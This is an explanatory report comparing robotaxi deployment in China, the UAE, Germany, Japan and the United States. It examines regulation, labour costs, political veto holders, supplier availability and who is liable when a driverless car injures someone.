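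California punished only one company, so Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and could keep growing. The Chinese freeze applied to every company. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide could continue their existing services, but they could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. A national regulator can restrict a whole industry after one company's mistake, which may explain some of the difference in growth between the two countries in 2026. But the freeze cannot explain why Baidu's ride numbers were already flat before the failure.

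The freeway pause shows that even a partial stop measurably reduces ridership. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 9% fewer rides a week in California in July and August than in June. In September, when freeways were available again, weekly rides rose by about 24% to a record. Schools and offices also fill up again in September, so not all of the increase came from the freeways.

### Are Gulf drivers expensive?

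WeRide and Baidu run vehicles in the UAE that they also run in China, so the two countries offer a nearly controlled comparison in which wages, fares, regulators and customers differ. The United States does not fit into this comparison because it bans Chinese driving software in new cars from the 2027 model year, and Waymo does not operate in the Gulf.

S&P Global Mobility, a market research company, lists high labour costs among the reasons robotaxis are viable in the Gulf, along with open regulators, state support and growing demand for ride-hailing. It gives no wage figure. Dubai's taxi drivers earn modest pay, mostly from commission. The rough figures below assume that a taxi needs two drivers to stay on the road for most of the day.

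| | Pay per driver and month | Saved per car and year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $3,100 | About $74,000 |
| Dubai | $700 to $1,600 | $17,000 to $38,000 |
| Large Chinese cities | $900 to $1,200 | $22,000 to $29,000 |

Employers in Dubai often also pay for housing, visas and health insurance, which could add several thousand dollars per car. Even then, the saving from a robotaxi would be well below that in the United States and fairly close to that in China. Drivers' pay would have to be about twice the highest figure in the table for a robotaxi to save as much in Dubai as it does in the United States. High labour costs are therefore a poor explanation for why the Gulf adopted robotaxis early, though they may be a weak reason to prefer Dubai to Wuhan.

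Higher fares are a better reason for Chinese robotaxi companies to expand to the UAE. The shortest taxi ride in Dubai costs more than three dollars, while in 2024 some Baidu rides in Wuhan cost passengers as little as 4 yuan (about 60 cents). In China, robotaxi companies compete with each other and with very cheap human drivers, and S&P Global Mobility describes profits in mainland China as elusive.

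WeRide's robotaxi revenue exceeded 100 million yuan (15 million dollars) for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Over 90% of it came from abroad, although most of the company's cars are in China. The Chinese fleet earned at most about 10 million yuan that quarter, which about 260 cars could earn, assuming 21 rides a day at 20 yuan each. Either most of WeRide's cars in China carried few paying passengers, or the fares were very low.

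WeRide supplies the technology and remote support abroad, while local partners pay for the fleet and run it. Its income in the Gulf therefore depends partly on how much those partners will invest before the service makes money. WeRide says that its Guangzhou operation now earns more per car than it costs, but 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) points out that the company has not published the amount per car. Across the whole company, WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research and development in the third quarter.

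### A country with few veto holders

The other explanation for the UAE's early start is that hardly anyone there can oppose robotaxis. Almost all taxi drivers are foreigners, and their right to stay in the country usually depends on their job. The UAE has no independent trade unions, and strikers risk losing their visas.

Dubai's government regulates taxis through its Roads and Transport Authority, which also signed the agreements with the robotaxi companies. It wants 25% of all trips in the emirate to be driverless by 2030, which is easier to achieve because the target includes the driverless metro. The government also owns about three quarters of Dubai Taxi Company, the emirate's largest taxi company and Baidu's local partner. That company stands to gain a fleet that needs no drivers, whereas taxi owners in many other cities fight robotaxis because they stand to lose their business.

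China is the most useful comparison because its drivers also lack independent unions. Yet when Wuhan residents protested in 2024 over the jobs that Baidu's cars might take, regulators froze new permits for several months to calm them. The Chinese government evidently worries about unrest among its own citizens, while Dubai has less reason to worry about drivers it can send home. This difference and Waymo's absence from the American Northeast both fit the view that drivers' political influence affects how fast robotaxis spread.

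Migrant workers in the UAE have some power. In May 2022, Deliveroo dropped a plan to cut its Dubai delivery riders' pay after they stopped work. A protest against robotaxis, however, would challenge a state project rather than a private company's decision.

Roads may also help explain where robotaxis spread. The Baidu manager quoted earlier told Xinhua that modern infrastructure was one of the UAE's attractions. Dubai and Abu Dhabi have wide roads and little rain, as does Phoenix, where Waymo started. Phoenix also had a permissive state government, so it is unclear from either Phoenix or the UAE whether the roads or the rules mattered more.

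Where few parties can block robotaxis, the first cars can get on the road sooner, but somebody still has to buy more of them and attract passengers. WeRide's fleet in the Middle East grew from about 400 to about 600 cars between the end of July and the end of October 2026, while its fleet in the rest of the world grew by roughly a fifth. If all 600 were in the UAE, there would be about 75 per million residents of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, compared with about 100 per million in Phoenix, where Waymo has 500 or more cars. The UAE looks far ahead of the United States as a whole mainly because most of its people live in two large cities that both have robotaxis.

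Dubai's robotaxi fleets are still small. In 2025, Baidu planned to have 100 cars there by the end of that year and at least 1,000 by 2028. Its local partner later set a target of 50 for the first driverless year. Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Uber has committed $50 million to extend driverless rides to Downtown Dubai and the financial district by 2027 (The National, 2026, *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027*). So far, its driverless rides with Baidu have covered only Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim, two largely residential coastal districts. Rides per car will be a fairer measure of demand once the cars reach the centre.

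## Robotaxis in Germany and Japan

Germany legalised driverless cars in ordinary traffic in 2021, and Japan's law took effect in April 2023. In early December 2026, passengers in both countries still could not book a taxi without a safety driver. Dubai, which passed its law only in 2023, has had paid driverless rides since August 2026. Since legal permission did not bring early service, the delay must come from how authorities apply the laws, the supply of cars or the money to be made.

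### What the two laws require

Neither law lets a company simply put a driverless car on the road. An operator needs approvals from several bodies.

| Step | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | Transport ministry |
| Operating area | Authority chosen by each state | Public safety commission of the prefecture, which oversees the police |
| Paid passengers | Local licensing authority | Transport ministry |
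| Person on duty during operation | Technical supervisor | Supervisor for automated operation |

In Germany, the KBA must be satisfied that the car can obey traffic rules without a driver. If the car cannot handle a situation or loses its radio link, it must stop by itself in as safe a place as possible. The technical supervisor is a person who can switch the system off remotely and approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, but who does not steer and need not watch each car all the time. Unlike the Chinese guidelines, the law does not limit the number of cars per supervisor. The vehicle's keeper, normally the operator, pays for harm the car causes and must inspect the whole vehicle every 90 days. The government issued the detailed rules in July 2022, a year after the law.

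Developers can also get a test permit, which is easier to use. Momenta's permit from the KBA covers urban roads throughout Germany, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each city (Monika, 2026, *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich*). Regular driverless service requires the second step in the table, for which a company must deal with each state separately.

In Japan, the ministry approves the driving system and the conditions under which it may operate, such as the route, top speed and weather. The public safety commission then examines the operating plan and must hear the mayor's opinion. The operator must keep a supervisor on duty, usually at a remote screen, and send staff to the scene after an accident.

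### From application to service

The Japanese procedure was quick in its first case. Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui Prefecture, has seven-seat electric carts that run along two kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 kilometres an hour. The ministry approved the vehicle on 30 March 2023, the commission approved the operation on 11 May, and the carts began running without drivers on 21 May, seven weeks after the law took effect. One supervisor watches up to three carts.

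Eiheiji had tested the carts for years before it applied, and they follow a cable in the ground, so the speed of this approval is a poor guide to how quickly taxis could be approved for city traffic. After a cart brushed against a parked bicycle in October 2023, the operator suspended even this simple service until the following March. The Japanese government estimated that all the procedures usually took about 11 months, and in 2024 it set a target of two months.

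No robotaxi operator has yet completed the German procedure for starting driverless service. The longest record comes from Hamburg, where MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, runs shared vans for passengers going the same way. Its self-driving vans are part of the ALIKE project, which started in October 2023 with a budget of 52 million euros, half of it from the federal government.

| Step in Hamburg | Date | Months since the start |
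|---|---|---|
| ALIKE begins | October 2023 | 0 |
| MOIA carries selected, pre-registered residents | July 2026 | 33 |
| Original end of the project | October 2026 | 36 |
| Employees of Hochbahn, the city's transit company, ride in its buses (planned) | January 2027 | 39 |
| New end of the project | June 2027 | 44 |

MOIA and Hochbahn run ten vehicles each, and all still carry safety drivers, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*.

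It is hard to tell how much of this time was spent on approvals. ALIKE aims to build a booking system for driverless vehicles within public transport, which takes more coordination than a taxi service. The University of St. Gallen's *Robotaxis* (2026) describes a project in which two companies build the vehicles, Mobileye supplies the sensors and driving software, MOIA integrates them, MOIA and Hochbahn operate the service, and the city government oversees it. Waymo does most of this itself. The vehicle is also unfinished. Volkswagen plans to start series production of the self-driving van, the ID. Buzz AD, in Hanover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

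The authorities also seem to lack experience. In June 2026, nearly five years after the law took effect, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies used a university research car in Berlin to demonstrate how examiners could test a Level 4 operating area. AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* compared the exercise to a driving test. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* also covered the demonstration and reported that driverless vehicles could be in use from 2028, but that hurdles remain before they spread across the country.

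### Services and plans at the end of 2026

| City | Companies | Current stage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | MOIA | Free rides with a safety driver; over 1,000 people can book | More users |
| Munich | Uber and Momenta | Free rides in the north of the city, with a safety operator | More districts |
| Munich | Waymo | Mapping and preparation since autumn | Public driverless service towards the end of 2027 |
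| Tokyo | Waymo, with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO | Tests with Nihon Kotsu drivers on board | Public driverless service in 2027 |
| Tokyo | Wayve, a British developer | Trials due to begin by the end of 2026 | Not announced |

In Munich, Uber customers who have registered may get a self-driving car when they order certain ordinary rides. The rides there and in Hamburg are free, so neither service yet shows what Germans would pay. Waymo still needs permission from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) and from state and city authorities, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung's *Robotaxis in München*.

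Tokyo is further along than Munich. Waymo announced its plans for the city in December 2024 in *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip*, and its cars have driven in seven central wards since April 2025, at first under manual control. By September 2026, they drove themselves with Nihon Kotsu crews supervising. The partners plan to expand gradually to around 100 cars, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, and the date depends on national and local approval. In a city of 14 million people, 100 cars would be about 7 per million residents, compared with about 100 per million in Phoenix.

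Japanese carmakers are involved mostly as builders. In October 2026, the news agency Jiji reported that Toyota and Waymo would launch Japan's first driverless taxis in 2027 (*Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026)). Toyota's announcement (2026) is more cautious, describing 2027 as the year the companies begin to test and validate a fleet of Toyota's bZ4X electric cars. The first paying passengers in Tokyo may therefore ride in other Waymo cars. Toyota plans to build passenger cars with its own self-driving system from 2028. Nissan has tested self-driving vans in Yokohama and aims to start a service there from fiscal year 2027.

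### Suppliers that gave up or came late

Digital Journal's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026), an AFP report from June, described European trials as seven years behind schedule. That implies a target of 2019, close to the forecasts of the mid-2010s, when many companies and forecasters expected driverless cars on public roads by 2020, according to the St. Gallen report. Neither Germany nor Japan then had a law for driverless cars, but nobody had a finished robotaxi to sell. The delay is five years if measured from the German law.

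Companies did announce services during those years:

- In September 2021, weeks after the German law took effect, Mobileye and the car rental company Sixt announced a robotaxi service in Munich for 2022. It never opened to the public.
- Volkswagen planned driverless vans in Hamburg for 2025 with Argo AI, an American developer it owned jointly with Ford. The two carmakers stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and Volkswagen had to start again with Mobileye.
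- Honda planned driverless taxis in Tokyo from early 2026 with Cruise, and the plan ended when General Motors gave up Cruise's taxi business.

The owners of Argo and Cruise stopped paying for development, and no German or Japanese regulator had refused either company a permit. The reason for the failure in Munich is less clear. Waymo, the supplier that succeeded, raised 5.6 billion dollars in 2024 alone, about ninety times the whole budget of ALIKE, and expanded in the United States first.

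Comparing the time from announcement to service makes the supplier's arrival look even more important:

| City | Supplier's announcement | Driverless rides for the public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai (Baidu) | March 2025 | August 2026 | 17 months |
| Munich (Waymo) | August 2026 | End of 2027 (planned) | About 16 months |
| Tokyo (Waymo) | December 2024 | 2027 (planned) | 25 to 36 months |

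If Waymo keeps to its plan, Munich will take about as long as Dubai did to go from announcement to service, and will start later almost entirely because it was announced 17 months later. But only Dubai's interval is complete, and the others are based on planned start dates. Waymo's London service had no approvals in late August, a month before its planned start, and Munich may also face delays. Tokyo's longer interval includes adapting the cars to left-hand traffic, so it doesn't measure regulatory delay alone.

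A missing domestic supplier can't be the whole reason, since the UAE has none either. The UAE persuaded foreign companies to come, and a company choosing its next country will consider how many authorities it has to convince. In Dubai it has to convince only one, which wants the service, while in Munich it has to convince a federal authority, a state authority and the city. In Waymo's *Servus München* (2026), a federal official praised Germany's legal certainty, while Florian Herrmann, who heads the Bavarian state chancellery, promised to "cut red tape and remove regulatory barriers". The procedure may therefore have delayed robotaxis in Germany by putting suppliers off before they applied. There is little direct evidence for this, because companies rarely explain why they stayed away from a country.

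### Vehicle limits and taxi licences

EU rules from 2022 let manufacturers get approval for fully automated vehicles, but only in small series of up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. No project in Germany has come close to this number, and Waymo's entire American fleet is about two and a half times the annual limit, so the limit cannot have delayed the first services. It could still have discouraged carmakers, who need to spread development costs over many vehicles, and it would have constrained a successful operator that wanted to cover several cities.

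Taxi licensing in Germany affects how robotaxi companies enter the market more than when they enter. German cities can limit the number of taxis, but Uber works with private-hire companies, whose numbers cities do not cap. Private-hire cars have to return to base after a trip unless they have a new booking, which would make robotaxis drive more kilometres empty. MOIA and Hochbahn avoid the conflict over licensing by offering their rides as part of public transport. German taxi associations have fought Uber for years, but there is no sign that they have delayed the current robotaxi tests.

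Japanese taxi companies have more influence. They kept private drivers out of ride-hailing until 2024, and the rules that replaced the ban still put those drivers under the management of taxi companies. Waymo avoided a conflict with the industry by making Nihon Kotsu, one of the largest operators in Tokyo, its partner. The president of Nihon Kotsu describes the service as coexisting with human-driven taxis, which is easy with about 100 cars in a city that has roughly 40,000 taxis. Taxi companies may have helped to keep the planned fleet small, though a first fleet in a new country would probably be small anyway.

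Government caution is hard to measure, but Malay Mail (2026), citing The Japan Times, reported that Japan had been more careful than China or the United States. Mai Niizoe, a researcher in Tokyo, thought the government probably wanted to see the first robotaxis by 2027. Waymo and Nissan are aiming for the same year, so the government's wishes may have influenced their timing as much as any legal deadline.

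### Would a robotaxi pay in Munich or Tokyo?

Based on the estimates below, robotaxis would probably be more profitable in Germany and Japan than in Dubai. The estimates assume two drivers per car, as for Dubai and China, and ignore employers' social contributions. German drivers often earn little more than the minimum wage, 13.90 euros an hour in 2026, and Japanese taxi drivers earn about 4.2 million yen a year. The St. Gallen report cites a 2024 estimate that a robotaxi costs more than 200,000 dollars.

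| | Pay saved per car and year | Years to cover 200,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $74,000 | 2.7 |
| Germany | About $64,000 | 3.1 |
| Japan | About $54,000 | 3.7 |
| Dubai | $17,000 to $38,000 | 5 to 12 |

These figures leave out remote staff, cleaning, upkeep and insurance, so actual payback times are longer. The dollar amounts also change with exchange rates. Chinese cars cost far less than 200,000 dollars, which strengthens the case for using them in Dubai, but the same companies could use them in Germany, where each car would save more. On wages alone, Germany and Japan should have had robotaxis before the UAE, so low expected savings don't explain their delay.

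Running costs are a better argument against early entry. The St. Gallen report puts the current cost of an American robotaxi at about 5 to 10 dollars per kilometre, well above the cost of a normal taxi, and cites forecasts of 0.40 to 1.10 dollars in Europe and the United States by 2035. A company that entered Germany in 2023 would have lost money on every ride. But Waymo lost money in American cities and expanded there anyway. Its investors were paying for a future market, and it made sense to start where Waymo already had engineers, maps and permits.

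Good public transport may lower the number of robotaxis a city eventually needs, but it doesn't seem to keep suppliers out of large cities. The researchers in St. Gallen expect robotaxis to bring little extra benefit in European cities, which already offer many ways to get around, and more in the countryside. Waymo chose Tokyo, which has one of the densest rail networks in the world, for its first tests abroad. Trains there stop for the night, and the companies advertise the service for people who are out after the last train.

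Trips in the countryside are longer, and with few passengers it is hard to fill a shared van. The St. Gallen researchers see a conflict between profit and public benefit and suggest that some regions include robotaxis in subsidised public transport. Germany has put public money into this kind of service from the start, and the researchers describe Europe as the region with the most projects, most of them small and closed to the public. A subsidised pilot can run for years without having to earn a profit, which removes one reason to hurry. MOIA does not depend on its home market. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports that it planned to launch in the United States later in 2026 with Uber and Beep, a shuttle operator.

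### Why Japan's driver shortage has not sped things up

The number of drivers at Japanese taxi companies fell by about a fifth between 2019 and 2023, and many who remain are near or past retirement age. If a shortage of workers leads firms to automate, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found for factories, Japan should have been among the first countries with robotaxis.

A factory short of welders in the 1990s could order robots from several Japanese makers and install them without a permit, but a taxi company short of drivers in 2023 had no driverless cars to order. A shortage creates demand and can encourage companies to develop the machine over decades, but it could not make up for Cruise's collapse within a year or two. The effect Acemoglu and Restrepo measured also works through wages, which respond weakly in the Japanese taxi trade because drivers earn a share of the fares and the government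 has to approve fare increases. When drivers are scarce, customers mostly wait longer, and the wage that a robotaxi would save rises only after the next fare increase. Tokyo's fares went up in 2022 for the first time in 15 years.

Japan's government also had faster remedies for the taxi shortage that work with ordinary cars. In 2024, it allowed private drivers to carry passengers at times and places where taxis are scarce, and it opened taxi driving to foreigners under a visa scheme for skilled workers.

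The shortage is most serious in small towns, which have lost bus routes and taxi companies but have too few passengers to attract a commercial operator like Waymo. They get subsidised shuttles instead, like the carts in Eiheiji. Tokyo can attract Waymo, but it still has plenty of taxis, and both Waymo and Nihon Kotsu present the service there as a way to help with future shortages.

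## Who pays when a driverless car crashes

A driverless taxi turns right at a green light and hits a pedestrian who also has a green light. Its software mistook her for a reflection. The company had maintained the car properly, the staff in its control centre had received no warning, and the pedestrian had done nothing wrong. Compensation for her treatment, lost earnings and pain comes to 500,000 dollars.

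Traffic law usually starts with whether a driver was careless, but a driverless car has no driver. The Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual congress on German traffic law, expects trust in driverless cars to depend partly on who is liable when they fail. The table shows what the pedestrian could do in five places. California stands in for the United States because each state has its own liability law.

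| | Who pays first | What she must prove | Cap | Who can be sued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Insurer of the car's keeper | That the car injured her | €10 million per accident | Maker; remote supervisor if careless |
| Japan | Compulsory insurer, then the operator | That the car injured her | None for the operator | Maker |
| California | The robotaxi company, usually after a settlement | Carelessness or a defect | None | Other companies that supplied the car |
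| Shenzhen | Compulsory insurer, then the owner and manager | That the car was responsible | None for the owner | Maker or seller |
| Dubai | Operator or its insurer | That the car caused the harm | None in the law | Whoever really caused the harm |

### Germany and Japan

In Germany, the pedestrian claims from the car's keeper, usually its operator. Section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act* makes the keeper strictly liable, which means paying for injuries the car causes while in operation even if nobody was careless. The only exception is force majeure, such as an avalanche. Technical defects generally do not count, according to *Autonomes Fahren – Rechtslage und Markteinführung in Deutschland*, a paper by the German parliament's research service (2026). Every car must have liability insurance, and the pedestrian can claim directly from the insurer.

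The 2021 law on driverless cars kept this system and doubled the caps for these cars, to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries in one accident and 2 million for property damage. If the claims exceed the cap, each victim gets a proportionally smaller share. A victim who can prove carelessness may claim more under general civil law. The 2021 law also removed an exemption for driverless vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour, so the keeper of a slow shuttle is strictly liable too.

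If a human were driving, the pedestrian could also sue the driver, whom German law presumes to be at fault. A driverless car's remote technical supervisor is liable only if the pedestrian proves that the supervisor was careless. The bill for the 2021 law required the car's keeper to insure the supervisor as well, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Japan reaches almost the same result by a different route. Under the *Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents* (1955), whoever puts a car into use for their own benefit must compensate the people it injures. Operators escape only if they prove three things together:

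1. They and the driver took due care.
2. The victim or someone else acted carelessly or on purpose.
3. The car had no defect in its structure or function.

In the pedestrian's case, the operator might prove the first point but cannot prove the second, since nobody else was at fault, so it has to pay even if engineers find no defect in the car. The act does not cover damage to property.

Japan kept its existing system of operator liability and compulsory insurance for automated cars, according to an overview by SIP-adus, a government research programme. The compulsory insurance pays up to 40 million yen (about 260,000 dollars) for a permanent disability but only 1.2 million yen (about 8,000 dollars) for an injury that heals. The operator owes any damages above these limits and would normally have voluntary insurance to cover them.

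In both countries, the insurer can try to recover what it paid from the maker. This is often slow in Germany, according to the parliament's research service, because insurers struggle to prove a software fault and have limited access to the car's data. By then, the pedestrian already has her compensation. The dispute also matters less where the operator and the maker belong to the same group, as MOIA and Volkswagen do.

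### California

The pedestrian has the hardest case in California, where she has to prove either negligence or a defect. A negligence claim would fail because everyone involved in this crash took reasonable care. She might argue that the company should have tested the software more, but that would contradict the premise that no one was careless.

That leaves product liability. In California, the maker of a defective product is strictly liable, even to bystanders, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective. Courts may find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For complicated machines, they tend instead to weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Once the pedestrian shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. Both sides would need expert witnesses. A robotaxi company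 could also argue that strict liability does not apply to it because it sells rides, not cars, and it is uncertain how a court would rule.

California does not cap compensation for these crashes, and a jury can add punitive damages. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars, most of it in punitive damages, over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and the human driver bore most of the blame. Cruise reportedly paid between 8 and 12 million dollars to the pedestrian its robotaxi dragged in San Francisco, which is roughly the German cap for a whole accident.

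Companies with a California permit must carry five million dollars in insurance, post a bond for that amount or prove that they can pay it themselves. This would cover the pedestrian's claim ten times over, though she might wait years for the money if the company refused to settle.

### Shenzhen and Dubai

China's national traffic law treats pedestrians more generously than drivers. If a car hits a pedestrian who was not at fault, the car's side pays. If the pedestrian alone was at fault, the car's side still pays up to 10% of the damages. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars), and the police decide who was at fault.

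China's national law does not settle who "the car's side" is when nobody is driving. Shenzhen was the first mainland city to regulate this, in *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone*, which took effect in August 2022. If a car without a driver is responsible for an accident, its owner and manager pay. If a defect caused the damage, they can then claim from the manufacturer or seller. The car must store data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident, and the authorities can use the data as evidence. Its owner must buy third-party insurance on top of the compulsory policy. Shanghai also requires companies to have compulsory and commercial insurance before they test driverless cars (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024).

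The Shenzhen chapter on accidents applies only to fully registered cars. Many robotaxis operate under permits for tests and "demonstration applications", which have separate rules that make the company running the trial responsible. National test rules from 2021 also require five million yuan (about 750,000 dollars) of cover per car. The pedestrian would most likely claim from the same company in either case.

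Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 has a single article on compensation. The operator pays for harm the car causes to people or property and can then recover the money from whoever really caused it. The Roads and Transport Authority is exempt. The operator must have a third-party policy from a UAE-based insurer, according to Al Tamimi's *Navigating the Road Ahead*. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons compared the approach to the strict liability that has long applied to owners of ordinary cars.

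An operator is anyone the authority permits to carry out activities with driverless cars, including the owner (Saoudi, Abu Tayeh and Kim, *Driverless Cars and Delivery Drones*). A robotaxi may therefore have several operators, such as a technology company and a local taxi company. Alqaydi (2025), in *The Legal Nature of the Operator's Liability*, finds the definition of an operator and the type of liability unclear, and recommends detailed regulations. She also reads the law as covering only Level 5 cars, because it defines a self-driving car as one that moves without any human intervention. Dubai still licenses Level 4 cars, but a defendant could argue in court that the law does not cover them.

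### The EU's new rules on defective products

The pedestrian in Munich could also sue the car's maker, and this will become easier from 9 December 2026. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will then replace rules from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, so the developer of a driving system can be liable for it just as a brake maker can be liable for its brakes.

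The maker remains liable without proof of carelessness, but the victim still has to show a defect, the damage and a link between them. The directive helps her in three ways:

- **Evidence:** If she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant data. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity:** If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link as long as she shows that it is likely.
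- **Updates:** The maker remains responsible for defects that come from its software updates or from a failure to provide safety updates.

Insurers that have compensated a victim can generally take over the victim's claim, so these rules should also help them recover money from makers, which is a slow process. The directive no longer lets countries cap total liability for one defect, as Germany did at 85 million euros. Countries can still exempt makers from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence may become important for software that learns from data.

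Germany wrote the directive into national law only weeks before the deadline. The Bundestag first debated the government's bill on 4 March 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026) and passed it in the second week of October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new act covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Products that reached the market by 8 December stay under the old act, according to BVMed (2026), an association of medical device companies. The vans already driving in Hamburg therefore fall under the old act, while cars that Waymo brings to Munich for its planned service in 2027 would probably fall under the new one.

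The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove carelessness by those who develop or use AI systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to the pedestrian, since German law does not require her to prove carelessness, but the directive could have helped someone who needed to sue the technical supervisor.

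### Does strict liability slow robotaxis down?

One argument is that strict liability slows the spread of driverless cars. A strictly liable company pays for every accident its cars cause, including those that reasonable care could not have prevented, so its costs are higher than under a negligence rule. The opposite argument is that a clear rule makes the risk insurable, because an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost, but doesn't need to predict how a jury will judge a piece of software.

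For both arguments, the relevant comparison is between a robotaxi and the taxi it replaces. A German or Japanese taxi company is already liable for nearly all the injuries its human-driven cars cause, so removing the driver adds hardly any legal risk. In California, a crash that would have led to a claim against a driver with ordinary insurance leads instead to a claim against a technology company with billions of dollars. If liability were holding robotaxis back, the effect should have been strongest in the United States.

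Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. The human baseline came from Swiss Re, a reinsurer, and was based on more than 500,000 claims.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
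|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | −88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | −92% |

With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 70% to 99% by chance alone. Both claims were still open, and Waymo and Swiss Re, which ran the study together, were not neutral observers. The human baseline mostly reflects private cars, not taxis. Even if the reduction is only about 70%, though, an insurer could charge Waymo much less than a human driver for injury coverage.

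These rates can be used to estimate the liability cost in the payback formula. Based on the ride numbers and distances given earlier, a Waymo car in California drives roughly 71,000 miles a year. Over that distance, it would cause 0.0056 injury claims a year at Waymo's rate and 0.073 at the human rate.

| Cost of an average injury claim | Yearly cost at Waymo's rate | Yearly cost at the human rate |
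|---|---|---|
| $30,000, roughly the American average | $170 | $2,200 |
| $500,000, as for our pedestrian | $2,800 | $36,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $5,600 | $73,000 |

If every injured person had a claim as large as our pedestrian's, liability would cost a robotaxi as safe as Waymo's about 4% of the $74,000 it saves in drivers' pay in the United States. A taxi with a human driver would cost more to insure against the same claims, so the formula should count only the difference, which is a small saving for a safe robotaxi. Strict liability favours safer cars here, because a company that pays for every accident saves money on each one it avoids.

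Insurers worry most about a risk that averages leave out. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one bad update could cause a hundred crashes in a day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes independently. Baidu's failure in Wuhan stopped up to 100 cars at once. Germany's cap applies to each accident separately, so a hundred serious crashes could cost as much as a billion euros. Claims data from a period without such a failure are little help in estimating how likely one is.

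### What happened to medical implants

The best evidence that liability can hold back a technology comes from medicine. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the manufacturer, Vitek, which went bankrupt. They then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed, and large chemical companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

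Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, which did not depend on the suppliers of implant materials in the same way. After the lawsuits against those suppliers, implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patents for the materials themselves did not change significantly. Innovation fell among the companies that made implants, even though their suppliers faced the legal risk. In 1998, Congress passed a law that shields suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

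DuPont was in an unusual position because it faced enormous legal costs over a product that earned it almost nothing, so leaving the market was the obvious choice. Waymo develops the driving system, runs the service and collects the fares, so it bears most of the risk but also stands to gain the most. Companies that supply sensors or ordinary cars to robotaxi fleets are closer to DuPont's position. They earn relatively little from each robotaxi, and a lawyer will name them in a lawsuit if they have money. Toyota, Hyundai and other carmakers have nevertheless agreed to supply vehicles, so there is no sign yet of a similar retreat.

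Liability can also encourage innovation. In the earlier *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that American states that limited doctors' malpractice liability later had fewer medical device patents. The risk of lawsuits gives doctors a reason to buy safer equipment, and limiting liability weakens that reason. Taxi companies that pay for their drivers' accidents have a similar reason to buy safer cars.

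### Legal risk and the number of robotaxis

The ranking below is a rough judgement of how much a company might have to pay for a serious injury in each country. American juries can award far more than courts elsewhere, while German and Japanese courts award moderate sums by comparison. Chinese courts base compensation for death on local incomes, and the UAE has long set a fixed sum of 200,000 dirhams (about 54,000 dollars) for an accidental death.

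| Country | Rank by likely payment | Driverless taxis, late 2026 | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | Over 3,600 | About 11 |
| Germany | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 4 | About 2,000 | About 1.4 |
| UAE | 5 | Up to 600 | Up to 55 |

The United States has the highest legal risk of the five countries but also the largest robotaxi fleet, which is the opposite of what we would expect if legal risk slowed deployment. The other four countries do fit that theory. China and the UAE have low payments and many robotaxis, while Germany and Japan have higher payments and none. But China also has its own suppliers, and the UAE has a single licensing authority and few people who can object. Because liability costs at most a few thousand dollars per car, these other differences are more likely causes.

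Clear liability rules do not predict early use of driverless cars. The German parliament's research service describes Germany's liability law for automated driving as one of the most modern in the world, but the country has had no driverless taxis. In the United States, robotaxi companies operate mostly under general negligence and product liability law, which courts developed for other products.

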